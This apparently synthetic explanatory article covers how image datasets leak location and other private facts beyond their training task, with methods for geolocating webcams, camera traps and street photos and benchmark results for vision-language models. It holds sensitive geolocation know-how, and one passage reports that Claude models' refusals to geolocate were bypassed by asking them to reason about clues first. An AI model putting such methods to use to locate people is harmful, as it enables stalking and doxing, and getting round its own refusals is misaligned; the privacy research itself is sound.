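# Task-Agnostic Visual Privacy Leakage in Image Datasets

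## What does an image dataset reveal beyond its training task?

Task-agnostic visual privacy leakage is the exposure of private information by an image dataset, regardless of the task the dataset was built for. Engineers build these datasets to train computer vision models, for instance to find cars in traffic or flag unusual behaviour on a station platform. Annotators label only the few things in each picture that the model has to learn, but the rest of the picture stays in the dataset. Anyone who obtains the dataset can look for where and when the pictures were taken, who was in them and what those people were doing.

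In a dashcam dataset for vehicle detection, the labels give only a bounding box and type for each vehicle. A single frame might also show a wet road in sunshine, long shadows from lamp posts, steep tiled roofs, two legible shop signs, and a cyclist carrying a delivery box. A car detector doesn't need these details, but the roofs and signs narrow down where the frame was recorded, and the shadows and wet road narrow down when. The delivery box gives a fair idea of how the cyclist earns a living.

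Real driving datasets look much like this. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen et al., 2018) describes 100,000 forty-second clips uploaded by tens of thousands of drivers through the dashcam company Nexar. One frame per clip has bounding boxes for ten object categories, and separate tags record the weather, scene type and time of day, so a detail that is useless for one task is the label for another. The clips also come with GPS recordings, and anyone who has those can find the location without studying the roofs. Visual clues to location matter most when the publisher has removed the coordinates and expects the location to stay private.

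### What counts as sensitive, and to whom

A dataset's training task is the job its makers collected and labelled it for, here vehicle detection. A task-irrelevant cue is anything visible in an image that this task does not need, such as the shop signs. A sensitive attribute is a fact about a person, group or place that someone has reason to keep private, such as location, religion or occupation. Attribute inference means predicting such a fact from an image. Geolocation is the special case of predicting where the image was taken.

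The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines sensitive data more narrowly, as personal data on matters such as ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation, according to the *Survey* of leakage from trained models by Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues (2021). Location is not on that list, yet *Not Where You Think* (2026) points out that it can reveal home and workplace addresses, daily routines and visits to private places. *Towards a Visual Privacy Advisor* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2017) takes a broader view, listing 68 privacy attributes that a picture can disclose, drawn from European and American privacy rules, the rules of social networks and shared photographs. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz then asked people how much each disclosure would trouble them, and how comfortable they would be sharing pictures that showed it. The two sets of answers did not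 match. Respondents underrated the risk in natural scenes with people or vehicles, such as family photographs and cars with readable number plates, which is a reason not to rely on the people in a dataset to notice what it exposes.

Dataset publishers usually respond with de-identification, which for images means hiding direct identifiers, mostly by blurring faces and number plates. Statisticians use the term more strictly. *De-Identifying Government Datasets*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, applies it to any process that removes the association between identifying data and the person they concern. A blurred picture can fail to meet that standard. *Privacy of Groups in Dense Street Imagery* (Franchi, Sandhaus and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2014 Canadian case in which a woman sued Google over a Street View picture taken outside her home. Google had blurred her face, but her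 number plate, her address and part of her body were visible, and the court found that these could allow others to identify her. Heavier blurring reduces utility, meaning how well the images serve the tasks people want them for. Nexar has since moved to blurring whole pedestrians, which makes some crowded images less useful, according to Franchi and colleagues.

How much a dataset leaks also depends on the attacker, who tries to infer a sensitive attribute. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes attackers by their goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. For images, the description has to cover what data the attacker can get, which tools they use and what they already know. In *VeilLens*, Jin, Li and Sun (2026) assume a non-expert with one shared photo, no metadata, and off-the-shelf tools such as search engines, public maps and vision-language models (AI models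 that take images and text and answer questions about them in words). They exclude platform insiders, people with private knowledge of the victim, and experts who investigate by hand. Franchi and colleagues assume an attacker closer to a police force, with 25 million street images and the time and coordinates of each. A safeguard that stops the first attacker may do little against the second.

Vision-language models have made weak attackers much more capable. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) reviews evidence that these models can infer demographics, location, socioeconomic status and lifestyle from seemingly innocuous pictures, and that an attacker can build a more detailed profile by combining several images.

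### The other "data leakage"

Machine-learning researchers mostly use "data leakage" to mean that images from a test set also appear in the training set, so the model is tested on pictures it has already seen. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, looked for such overlaps in seven popular datasets, including ImageNet and COCO, by searching the training images for close matches to each test image. Every dataset had some. Identical images tended to make up less than 3% of a test set, and near-identical ones as much as 7%. These overlaps make benchmark scores too high, or occasionally too low when the two copies have different labels, but they need not expose any private information. Jegorova and colleagues use the same phrase for the escape of private information from a trained model, so a paper's title alone does not show which problem it covers.

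Collecting driving data repeatedly in the same places can both inflate benchmark scores and compromise privacy. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes work on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two widely used driving datasets in which the same places appear across the training, validation and test sets. This inflates the scores of mapping models, because they are tested on places they have already seen. Splitting the data geographically, so that no place appears in more than one set, fixes the benchmark but not the privacy problem, because every image still shows where it was taken.

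### Separating what the labels reveal from what the images add

Write X for an image, Y for its task label and S for a sensitive attribute. Mutual information, written I(S;X), measures how much seeing X reduces uncertainty about S, on average over the dataset. The unit is the bit, and one bit is worth a halving of the number of equally likely candidates. In symbols,

I(S;X) = H(S) − H(S|X),

where H(S), the entropy of S, is the uncertainty before looking at the image and H(S|X) is the uncertainty left afterwards. If the image has no bearing on S, the two are equal and the mutual information is zero.

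Now suppose that the image determines the label, as it does when anyone could redraw the boxes by looking at the frame. A person who has the image then learns nothing further from the label, so I(S;X,Y), the information in the two together, equals I(S;X). The chain rule for mutual information splits the joint quantity into I(S;Y) + I(S;X|Y). Hence

I(S;X) = I(S;Y) + I(S;X|Y).

The term I(S;Y) is the information about S contained in the labels alone. The term I(S;X|Y) is the additional information about S that the images provide to someone who already has the labels, and it measures what the dataset exposes beyond its training task.

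Suppose a dataset comes from eight equally likely cities, so identifying the city takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The labels are boxes around cars, and cars are spread over the frames in the same way in every city, so the labels reveal nothing about the city and I(S;Y) = 0. Roofs and road markings in the images narrow the eight cities to two, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The images therefore leak I(S;X) = 3 − 1 = 2 bits about the city, all of which belong to I(S;X|Y).

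Suppose the label also marks trams, which appear in every frame from four of the cities and in no frame from the other four. The label then reveals 1 bit about the city. The images still narrow the choice to two cities, for 2 bits in all, so only 1 bit is left in the second term. An attacker who holds the images learns no more than before, but the publisher can no longer eliminate the leak by cleaning up the images, because the tram labels would still halve the list of possible cities.

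The averaging in the definition can understate exposure. If one frame in a hundred shows a sign with the city's name and the others show nothing useful, the average is 0.03 bits, even though the people in that one frame are fully exposed. Frames from the same drive can also reveal more together than separately. If two frames each leave two candidate cities, with only one in common, together they identify the city.

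Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, use the same split and call the labels' part the fundamental leakage of a task, since anyone allowed to learn the label can also learn whatever follows from it. In their example, a set of face photographs, the label "attractive" has a correlation of −0.31 with the label "male", so knowing the first label improves a guess at someone's gender even without seeing the photograph. They mostly measure leakage by how much it raises an attacker's success above a baseline guess, which is easier to test than mutual information. The two measures agree in the eight-city case, where the chance of naming the city rises from one in eight to one in two, a factor of four, or 2 bits.

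In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) use the newer names "imputation" for what follows from the label and "conditional leakage" for the rest. In their medical example, a hospital shares data from chest X-rays for detecting a collapsed lung. A chest tube in the X-ray reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment. Tubes are strongly associated with the diagnosis, so the diagnosis alone supports a guess about who has one. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, He, Li and colleagues could still detect who had a tube, even after applying a standard method for erasing that attribute from the data.

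The formula holds despite annotation errors if those errors are unrelated to S, but it fails when the label depends on information outside the image that is related to S. For example, Yu and colleagues propose using the GPS and motion recordings in BDD100K as targets for models that imitate the human driver, and a GPS track can locate a car more precisely than any frame.

A data owner seldom knows in advance which S an attacker will be after. *Variational Leakage* (2021) studies this situation. The training task does not offer much guidance either. A new task means a new Y, which changes how I(S;X) is split between the two terms, but the total stays the same because the images do. The leakage is task-agnostic in this sense, and a check against one task's labels does not carry over to the next.

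### Three routes to an attacker

The most direct way to find out what a dataset reveals is to inspect its images, by eye or with a model. Franchi and colleagues wanted to find food delivery workers in New York dashcam images, but their vision-language model did poorly with terms such as "food delivery worker". They instead asked it whether the image showed a bike rider with a box on their back, a cue they knew to associate with food delivery.

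An image can also reveal information through its features, the list of numbers into which a model turns it. Organisations store these features, also called an embedding, and reuse them for other tasks. He and colleagues note that hospitals have begun to share features in place of X-rays because features take up less storage and spare the recipient much of the computing. Features computed from an image alone cannot hold more information about S than the image does, but they can hold much of it in a convenient form. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) recovers tags and coherent descriptions of pictures from compressed features without reconstructing the pictures.

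*DriveDNA* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) presents a dataset of 4,121 drives by 465 volunteers. The raw video, with faces and number plates blurred, is available only under an agreement, but the video features are public. From these features alone, a simple model could re-identify drivers by matching recordings of the same person across different drives. It scored .937 on drivers who were not in its training data, where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The features also predicted the route at 347 times the rate of chance. When Wang and colleagues compared only stretches of driving under similar conditions, the re-identification score fell to .675, which suggests that the features had captured where people drive more than how. The public files are enough to repeat the experiment, and they can be used without accepting the agreement, which bans re-identification.

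The remaining route is to query a trained model without access to the images or features. Jegorova and colleagues distinguish query access, where the attacker chooses inputs and sees outputs, from full access to the model's parameters, with intermediate cases in between. The danger is that the model may have learned attributes its objective did not require, an effect known as overlearning.

### Who is exposed

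Dashcam footage first exposes the driver, who rarely appears in it. The route passes their home and workplace, and DriveDNA shows how easily a model can link one trip to another. Wang and colleagues obtained informed consent from their drivers and paid them.

Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *More effort is needed to protect pedestrian privacy*, object that large datasets for driving and surveillance research often capture pedestrians without consent or anonymisation. This can harm people even if nobody is named. Franchi and colleagues list groups that street images make visible: protesters and congregations, nurses and construction workers, a crowd at a crossing, and people who share an age or a disability. Group privacy is such a group's interest in not being found or profiled. For example, an inspector could find unlicensed food vendors just by knowing the corner where they tend to stand.

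An image can reveal where it was taken even if no one is in it. In *SVIA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) classify people, vehicles and traffic signs as direct sources of leakage. They classify road markings, irregular surfaces and distinctive buildings as indirect sources, which can reveal the city. Blurring faces and number plates leaves these indirect sources visible.

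## How do weather, light and buildings give away a location?

Weather and light can reveal a camera's location even when no recognisable landmark is in view. In *Geolocating Static Cameras* (2007), Jacobs, Satkin and colleagues estimated the locations of such webcams from how their images changed with the time of day and the weather.

### Locating a webcam from daylight and cloud

Dawn, dusk and clouds change the brightness of an outdoor scene at times that vary from place to place, so over a long enough period the sequence of changes is specific to one area. Images from two webcams a mile apart can still be hard to match, because one may show a car park and the other a harbour, with almost nothing in common except the light.

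Jacobs and colleagues worked around this with principal component analysis, which describes a series of images as an average image plus a few fixed patterns, each added in an amount that varies from image to image. The patterns depend on the scene, but the amounts, called coefficients, change over the day in much the same way on every camera. On most cameras, one coefficient separates day from night and changes abruptly at dawn and dusk, while two others follow the sun across the sky and vary less under cloud. The researchers kept only these three curves for each camera, so the rest of the calculation did not depend on what the camera was pointing at.

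They then took images from a US weather satellite, taken at the same times as the webcam's images. Each satellite pixel covers a known patch of ground, and its brightness over time shows when clouds passed over that patch. For each pixel, they found the weighted sum of the camera's three curves that best matched the pixel's brightness curve, and scored the pixel by how close the match was. The highest-scoring pixel gives the camera's estimated location.

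Write g for one pixel's brightness at a series of moments, shifted so that its average is zero and scaled so that its squares add up to one. Write V for the camera's coefficients, with one row per moment and one column per curve. The score is

score = gᵀV(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀg.

It is the share of the pixel's variation that the camera's curves can account for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

Suppose there is one curve and four noon images, the first two clear and the last two overcast, with coefficients 1, 1, −1, −1. Pixel A has brightness 10, 20, 50, 40, because cloud looks bright from above. Its average is 30, so the deviations are −20, −10, 20, 10. Multiplying each deviation by the coefficient for the same moment and adding the products gives −60. The score is the square of that sum, 3,600, divided by the product of the sums of squares of the coefficients and the deviations, 4 × 1,000, which gives 0.9.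 Pixel B has brightness 10, 40, 20, 50 and scores 400 / 4,000 = 0.1, so the camera is more likely to be under pixel A. The minus sign doesn't matter, since a scene that darkens under cloud should match a pixel that brightens.

Four moments would be far too few with three curves, because the curves could generally be combined to fit any four such numbers exactly, and every pixel would score 1. Jacobs and colleagues used 300 satellite images in each test. They located most cameras to within 50 miles (80 km) of their true position. The mean error was 44.6 miles (72 km), or 23.78 miles (38 km) without eight large errors.

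The database behind this work held over 17 million images from 538 cameras across the United States, gathered over a year. The satellite test covered only two satellite views, one of the Maryland area and one of the Pennsylvania area, so the search began in roughly the right part of the country. The method needs accurate timestamps and a camera that stays still, so the researchers discarded cameras that had turned or zoomed during the test periods.

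An attacker without satellite images could use other webcams. In a second test, on 403 cameras over one week, Jacobs and colleagues compared each camera's curves with those of all the others. They then estimated its location as a weighted average of the positions of its three best matches. The mean error rose to 91.3 miles (147 km), but where other cameras stood nearby, the error was close to that of the satellite method.

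### What the sun reveals by itself

Sunrise and sunset times are enough for a rough position, even if the weather is ignored. The midpoint between them is solar noon, which depends on longitude. The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so if solar noon comes at 17:00 Greenwich time, five hours after noon at Greenwich, the camera is at about 75° west (a small correction depends on the date). The length of the day gives the latitude, through the formula

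cos H = −tan φ · tan δ,

where φ is the latitude, δ is the sun's angle north or south of the equator on that date, and H is half the day's length, converted to degrees at 15° per hour. On 21 June δ is about 23.4°. A 15-hour day then means a latitude of about 41° and a 14-hour day about 31°, so misjudging the length of the day by five minutes shifts the estimate by nearly a degree, or 100 km. At the equinoxes δ is zero and every place has a day of about 12 hours, so the day's length reveals almost nothing about latitude.

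The formula also depends on an accurate timestamp, because a four-minute clock error shifts the camera's estimated position by one degree of longitude, about 53 miles at the latitude of New York.

As a baseline, Jacobs and colleagues replaced the satellite images with a computed map of where the sun was up at each moment and ran the same matching procedure. They describe the result as weak localisation and give no average error for it. Later, Jacobs, Miskell and Pless, in *Webcam Geo-localization using Aggregate Light Levels*, used only the overall brightness of each image to gauge the sun's height, and the sun need not be visible. Cropping out the sky would therefore not be a reliable safeguard. Nudging the camera occasionally is not reliable either, because Jacobs, Roman and Pless (2008), in *Toward fully automatic geo-location and geo-orientation of static outdoor cameras*, added a check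 that detects when a camera has moved, even with only one image every half hour.

A shadow in a single picture can also show the sun's height. If a lamp post and its shadow are equally long, the sun is 45° above the horizon. At any given moment, the sun is at that height along a huge circle on the Earth's surface, centred on the place where it is directly overhead. Someone who knows the date and time can therefore place the picture somewhere on that circle. The shadow's direction would narrow the location to a point, but this requires the camera's compass bearing, which phones record in the file's metadata.

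Li, Qu and colleagues (2018), in *Validating the Contextual Information of Outdoor Images for Photo Misuse Detection*, used this geometry to detect photographs with false captions. Their algorithm corrects for perspective and estimates the sun's height from one upright object and its shadow, with an error of about 3°, or some 330 km on the ground. In one case, a video of an explosion was circulated as footage from Xuzhou, China, at 16:50 on 15 June 2017. The sun would have been 29° high then, but the shadows indicated a height between 52° and 58°. The video had been filmed in Baoding in April.

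This method is much better for disproving a claimed location than for finding an unknown one. With the correct date and time, Li and colleagues could detect a false location only if it was more than 400 miles (640 km) from the true one, which was New York in their example. Without the date and time, the circle could be almost anywhere.

### Red soil, a rock and blurred coordinates

Weather and sunlight vary over tens or hundreds of miles. Soil and rock vary over metres, so they can help an attacker who already knows the general area narrow down the location. Beery and Bondi (2021) tested this in *Can poachers find animals from public camera trap images?*, using pictures from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that ecologists leave in the wild. Ecologists often publish these pictures, but many replace the camera's true coordinates with a random point nearby, for instance within 1 km,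 to protect rare animals from poachers.

Beery and Bondi worked with the Mpala Research Centre in Kenya, which covers about 200 km² and had 100 such cameras. They chose a camera whose pictures showed reddish soil and a large rock. They used public elevation data to mark every place where the ground rose steeply, as it would at a large rock, and public satellite images to mark every patch of red ground. They widened the marked areas to allow for the distance between the soil and the rock, kept only the overlap, and marked the places from which a camera could see it.

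Beery and Bondi reduced the search area to 2.07 km² knowing only that the camera was somewhere in the park. Adding coordinates blurred by 1 km reduced it to 0.26 km², about 52 American football fields, which a person could search on foot. They describe this as an 87% reduction, which matches the drop from 2.07 to 0.26 km². The blurred coordinates alone leave a circle with a 1 km radius, or 3.14 km², so the reduction from that area is about 92%.

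The researchers tested only one camera, chosen because its surroundings looked recognisable. They expect a picture of dense undergrowth to be much harder to place. An older geolocation model, PlaNet, did badly on pictures from the same site, suggesting large areas of Kenya, Tanzania and South Africa. The experiment shows that blurred coordinates can fail to hide a location, but not how often this happens.

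Every picture from a fixed camera has the same background, so a publisher cannot protect the location by withholding the few most revealing pictures. From pictures taken at sunrise and sunset, Beery and Bondi could tell that one camera faced roughly south-southeast, and they estimate that such details could halve the search area again.

### Adding up weak cues

Most cues in an ordinary street picture only make some places more likely than others, whereas in the Kenyan example each patch of ground either fitted the picture or did not. The model prompt in *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists many such cues, including Spanish colonial façades, cobbled streets, road markings, the colour of the buses and people's clothing. Birch forest suggests a temperate climate and palm trees a tropical one.

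Bayes' rule combines the cues by multiplying the probability of each place before looking at the picture by the probability of seeing each cue there, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a dashcam frame comes from Lisbon, Munich, Dublin or Oslo, each equally likely. The frame shows a wet road, steep tiled roofs, birch trees and wooden house fronts. The table gives invented figures for how often a frame from each city would show each cue.

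| | Lisbon | Munich | Dublin | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet road | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Steep tiled roofs | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Birch trees | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Wooden house fronts | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.000025 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 | 0.0096 |
| Probability after all four cues | 0.2% | 14% | 3% | 83% |

Together, the four cues make Oslo 83% likely and reduce the uncertainty about the city from 2 bits to about 0.8. Taken separately, the wooden fronts would make Oslo 60% likely and the birches 53%, the roofs would make Oslo and Munich equally likely at 36% each, and the wet road would favour Dublin.

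Multiplying the figures assumes that the cues are independent within each city, but cues often occur together, and an attacker who overlooks this will be too confident. If Oslo's birches and wooden houses tend to be in the same suburbs, an attacker who has noticed the birches learns less from the houses. In the extreme case where the houses add nothing, Oslo's probability is only 59%.

Outside knowledge changes the attacker's starting probabilities. If the attacker knows that the company behind the dataset records mostly in Munich, and so considers Munich ten times as likely as each of the other candidates, the probability that the same frame is from Munich is 62%. Someone who has read the dataset's documentation may therefore reach a better answer than someone who is better at recognizing roofs. The blurred coordinates in Kenya had the same effect, because they ruled out most of the park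 before the soil and rock were considered.

*Not Where You Think* gives a real example from an attack in which a model lists the clues in a picture, then narrows down the country, state, city and street, searching the web as it goes. The picture showed a modern shopping street with flats above the shops and signs for three chains, Sephora, Blue Nile and Pinstripes. Each sign alone fits many places, but the model found a district of Austin, Texas, that had all three shops, then identified the apartment building the picture was taken from.

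### Which cues current models use

The best evidence on how models do this comes from *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 500 iPhone photographs in six parts of California, imitating the selfies and everyday pictures that people post online. They showed them to 13 models (the paper also gives the number as 14) and asked "Where is it?" They counted an answer as precise if it was within 1,850 feet (564 m) of the true position, the radius within which California's privacy law treats location data as sensitive.

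With one guess per picture, Gemini 2.5 Pro was precise on 19.73% of the pictures and GPT-5 on 17.40%. A group of 268 people without geolocation experience, recruited online, was precise on 6.01%. On a separate set of 50 Street View pictures from around the United States, with faces blurred, OpenAI's o3 was precise 34% of the time with web search and 16% without it. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

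Some models often declined to answer. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave a usable address for at most a quarter of the pictures. This was a weak safeguard, because when Luo and colleagues told them to reason about the visual clues first, the same models answered most of the questions they had left unanswered. Only about 4% of those extra answers were precise.

To find out which cues the models relied on, Luo and colleagues had o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write down the clues behind their answers. They kept 596 cases in which the model had named the right metropolitan area, and used another model to sort the clues into 102 categories. The ten most common were:

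- regional visual styles and architectural styles
- vegetation
- lighting conditions, including weather and shadows
- road layout
- the text on street signs and on regulatory signs
- address numbers
- licence plate patterns
- public waste bins and similar fixtures

Blurring number plates removes one of these ten clues, and blurring faces removes none. Architecture, vegetation, light and road layout are also hard to keep out of a street picture because they fill most of the frame.

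The clues a model lists are imperfect evidence of what determined its answer. Luo and colleagues also looked only at correct answers, so they left out cases in which the same cues misled a model. A better test is to cover a cue and ask again, which they did for a few pictures. When a steel cross was visible, o3 identified a particular church in Suzhou, China. After the cross was covered, it could name only the city, from the water and the skyline. But covering the key clue in a picture from Cleveland made no difference, because o3 worked out the same address from the waterfront and the railway tracks. Whether removing one cue protects a picture therefore depends on what else is in it.

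The models can even use reflections. Luo and colleagues included 46 pictures in which the surroundings appeared mainly in windows, car bodies or other shiny surfaces. These were the hardest to locate, and on average 3.54% of first guesses were precise. Still, o3 recognised the towers of Century City, in Los Angeles, reflected in the curved sensor housing of a self-driving car.

Landscape and climate help identify the region where a photograph was taken, and smaller details such as signs and buildings help narrow the location further. *Not Where You Think* tests its attack on 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world, after removing famous landmarks and anything that states the location directly. Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.71% of them within 1 km and 58.48% within 25 km. When it was right to within 1 km, its reasoning mentioned signs in 69.2% of cases, small street fixtures in 65.7%,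 building architecture in 55.9% and road infrastructure in 54.5%. When it got only the broad region right, it mostly relied on the type of environment (79.7%), plants (75.4%), climate (75.4%) and terrain (48.3%).

How an attacker uses the model matters most at street level. When simply asked for the location, GPT-5-mini placed 7.62% of the same pictures within 1 km. Having it list the clues first and then narrow down the location step by step, with web searches, more than doubled the share, to 16.95%. At 200 km the share rose by only a quarter, from 53.52% to 66.86%.

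Buildings also revealed location better than nature did in *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026), a test using 1,455 pictures from 80 countries that avoided landmarks and scenes full of text. GPT-5-mini named the right country for 79.2% of the pictures whose main cue was architecture and 75.0% of those whose main cue was road signs or language. It placed only 47.0% of the architecture pictures within 200 km of their true location, and fewer than 40% of the pictures that depended on vegetation or terrain. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, named the right country for 77.59% of all pictures, compared with 67.89% for graduates in geography and geology.

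Signs are useful to these models partly because of how the models are trained. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests how well a simple predictor can estimate a picture's coordinates from a model's features. For pictures of signs and text, the predictor had some success with features from models trained on images and text together, but not with features from models trained on images alone. A vision-only model can represent the shape of a sign without connecting the words on it to a place.

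Models also locate pictures more accurately in some parts of the world than in others. In *TimeSpot*, the same Gemini model recognised the country in 94% of pictures from the United States but only 57% of those from Mexico. *Where on Earth?* (2025), which tests models on 810 pictures from around the world, reports scores up to 42.7% higher in some regions than in others. It also finds that web search and longer reasoning do not reliably help when a picture contains few clues. A publisher who tests one model on pictures from one country cannot assume that the result holds elsewhere.

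### Weather in one picture and in a series

Weather reveals little about where a single undated picture was taken. It rains nearly everywhere, and in the four-city example the wet road did not help distinguish Munich from Oslo. Climate reveals more because it shapes vegetation and buildings, which remain visible when the weather changes. The best model in Wasi and colleagues' test identified the correct climate zone, out of five, for 73% of the pictures. Snow does help identify the season. GPT-5-mini got the season right for 69.4% of the pictures where snow or ice was the main clue to the time, compared with 60.5% where sun and shadows were the main clue.

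The time of day is much harder to estimate, although it is needed to work out a location from a shadow. The best model in the test came within an hour of the true time for 33.74% of the pictures, compared with 57.89% for the graduates. Models were better at telling apart broad phases such as afternoon and sunset, and their guesses at the exact time tended to fall on round hours. *GT-Loc* (2025) presents a model trained to estimate both the time and the place from the picture alone, so an attacker would not need to know either in advance.

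If a picture shows an overcast sky at a known date and time, anyone with archived satellite images can rule out every place that was clear then. If half of all candidate places were overcast, the picture provides one bit of information about the location. At that rate, ten pictures from the same camera on unrelated days would leave only about one in a thousand of the places whose weather is unrelated to the camera's. The remaining places are mostly near the camera and were under the same clouds, which is why the webcam method could locate a camera to within tens of miles but not to a street.

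Dataset publishers may supply the dates themselves. Weather and time-of-day tags, such as those in BDD100K, reveal little without a date but save an attacker some work when the date is known. The webcam method needs a fixed view and accurate timestamps. A surveillance camera that records for months can provide both, but a dashcam's view changes from frame to frame, so anyone trying to locate driving images has to rely mainly on the buildings, signs and road markings they show.

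## How precisely can driving images be located?

Current vision-language models can often locate a single driving image to within a few streets. Jin and colleagues tested this on 500 images from Cityscapes, a public dataset made for street-scene segmentation, which means labelling every pixel as road, car, building and so on. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro located 40.2% of the images to within 0.5 km and 74.4% to within 10 km.

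### One frame at a time

Jin and colleagues drew 25 images at random from each of 20 cities, 18 in Germany plus Strasbourg and Zürich. They gave the models the images at full resolution, so small signs stayed legible, and asked them to reason from country to city to street before giving a latitude and longitude. They took the correct coordinates from the recording car's GPS data. They then repeated the test after blurring all the text an automatic detector found.

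| Model | Within 0.5 km | Within 0.5 km, text blurred | Within 10 km | Within 10 km, text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.2% | 37.6% | 74.4% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.6% | 35.4% | 70.4% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.8% | 14.4% | 46.4% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.4% | 9.8% | 39.8% | 36.2% |

Someone who knew the 20 cities and always guessed the same one would be right about 5% of the time, so even the weakest model extracted substantial location information from the images. Guesses tended to fall either in the right city or well outside it. Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 73.6% of the images within 5 km of their true locations, and doubling the radius to 10 km added less than one percentage point. Finding the street was harder. Just over half of the images that Gemini 3.1 Pro placed within 10 km were also within 0.5 km, compared with 29% for GPT-5.2.

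The 0.5 km figures are less precise than they appear. A model that identifies only the city can still be counted as correct if it gives the coordinates of the centre, especially in a small town such as Weimar or Lindau. Conversely, the prompt asked for only two or three decimal places, and rounding to two can shift a point in Germany by up to 0.65 km, enough to turn a correct answer into a miss.

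GPT-5.2's results probably understate what OpenAI's models could do. In a separate check on 100 Cityscapes images, Jin and colleagues gave the older GPT-5 a slightly different prompt, and it placed half the images within 3.14 km, while GPT-5.2 placed only 39.2% of the 500 images within 5 km. Qwen3.5-122B, which anyone can download and run, had a median error of 95 km in the 100-image check. It usually got the country and region right but not the city.

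### What blurring the text changed

With the text blurred, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 13 of its 201 hits within 0.5 km and 22 of its 372 hits within 10 km, about 6% at both distances. Gemini 3 Flash relied somewhat more on text and lost 31 hits within 0.5 km. These small losses are unsurprising given the earlier evidence on buildings, vegetation and road layout, which stay visible when text is blurred.

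The drop after blurring the text measures only the information that the model could not get from the rest of the frame. Other cues can lead to the same place, as in the Cleveland picture described earlier, so the result does not show that text provides only 6% of the information about location. Jin and colleagues did not test how much the text reveals by itself, which would require keeping the text and hiding everything else.

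The blurring was also incomplete. The detector can miss small or slanted lettering, and a blurred shop sign keeps its colours and shape, which may be enough to recognise a chain. Some of the 37.6% may still come from signs. Jin and colleagues' examples of revealing details in Cityscapes include a direction sign naming Weimar, a pub sign advertising a regional beer, number plates (German plates begin with a code for the district) and a church tower in Krefeld. A perfect text blur would remove most of these, but not the church tower.

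Blurring number plates and signs would have left most of these images nearly as easy to locate as before.

### Had the models seen the pictures before?

Cityscapes has been public since 2016, and its publishers supply the car's GPS position for each frame. Copies may well be in the training data of large models. A model could have memorised where a picture was taken. It could also have recognised the dataset from its camera and the car bonnet at the bottom of the frame, which would narrow the search to the 50 cities that Cityscapes covers. In either case the results would exaggerate the risk to new dashcam footage.

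A model may also recognize a street from other photographs of it. This does not make the test unfair, because the same knowledge helps locate pictures that no model has seen, and any attacker can use it.

Jin and colleagues report no check for memorisation. They began each request with a random code, but this only keeps the provider's system from reusing an earlier answer. In *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues observe more generally that researchers rarely test such models on images that appear in no public dataset.

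One way to look for the effect is to change the dataset. Jin and colleagues also collected 200 images from Mapillary, a platform for sharing street-level pictures, taking ten from each of 20 cities around the world with at least 300,000 inhabitants. Gemini 3 Flash, the only model they tested on the unprotected pictures, placed 14.5% of them within 0.5 km, against 41.6% for Cityscapes, and 55.5% within 10 km, against 70.4%. The model could still often find the city, but it was much worse at finding the street.

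Memorisation could explain some of this drop, but so could differences between the pictures. The Mapillary set covers more of the world and more kinds of camera, and a guess at the centre of a large city is rarely within 0.5 km of the right street. The test does not rule out memorisation, because Mapillary's pictures are also public, with coordinates. It does make memorisation less likely, because the platform is so large that a model is unlikely to have learned the position of any one picture.

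Photographs that have never been online make a cleaner test, because models cannot have memorised them. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, tested models for the investigative group Bellingcat on 52 such photographs, chosen to be difficult, and accepted one set of coordinates per photograph. Several models located at least 10 of the 52 to within 1 km, and the best located more than half to within 25 km. Claude Opus, Claude Fable and Gemini 4 Argon did best. The set is small, so the margin of error for 10 hits out of 52 runs from about 11% to 32%.

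Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports a much larger test, on 6,000 Flickr photographs. The models had no metadata and no search or other tools. Claude Mythos Preview placed 23.7% of the photographs within 1 km, and its median error was 37.0 km. These photographs had also been online for years, so the researchers repeated the test on a separate set dating from after the models' training cutoff. The results were similarly distributed, which suggests that memorisation was not the main reason for the models' success.

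The table puts these results beside those of *Not Where You Think*, described earlier.

| Test | Pictures | Model | Within 1 km | Within a wider area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, Cityscapes | 500 driving images | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.8% | 70.4% within 10 km |
| Jin and colleagues, Mapillary | 200 street images | Gemini 3 Flash | 21.0% | 55.5% within 10 km |
| *Not Where You Think* | 525 outdoor photographs | Gemini 3 Flash | 25.7% | 58.5% within 25 km |
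| Postma and Ramalho | 52 unpublished photographs | Several models | at least 19% | over 50% within 25 km (best models) |
| Anthropic | 6,000 Flickr photographs | Claude Mythos Preview | 23.7% | half within 37 km |

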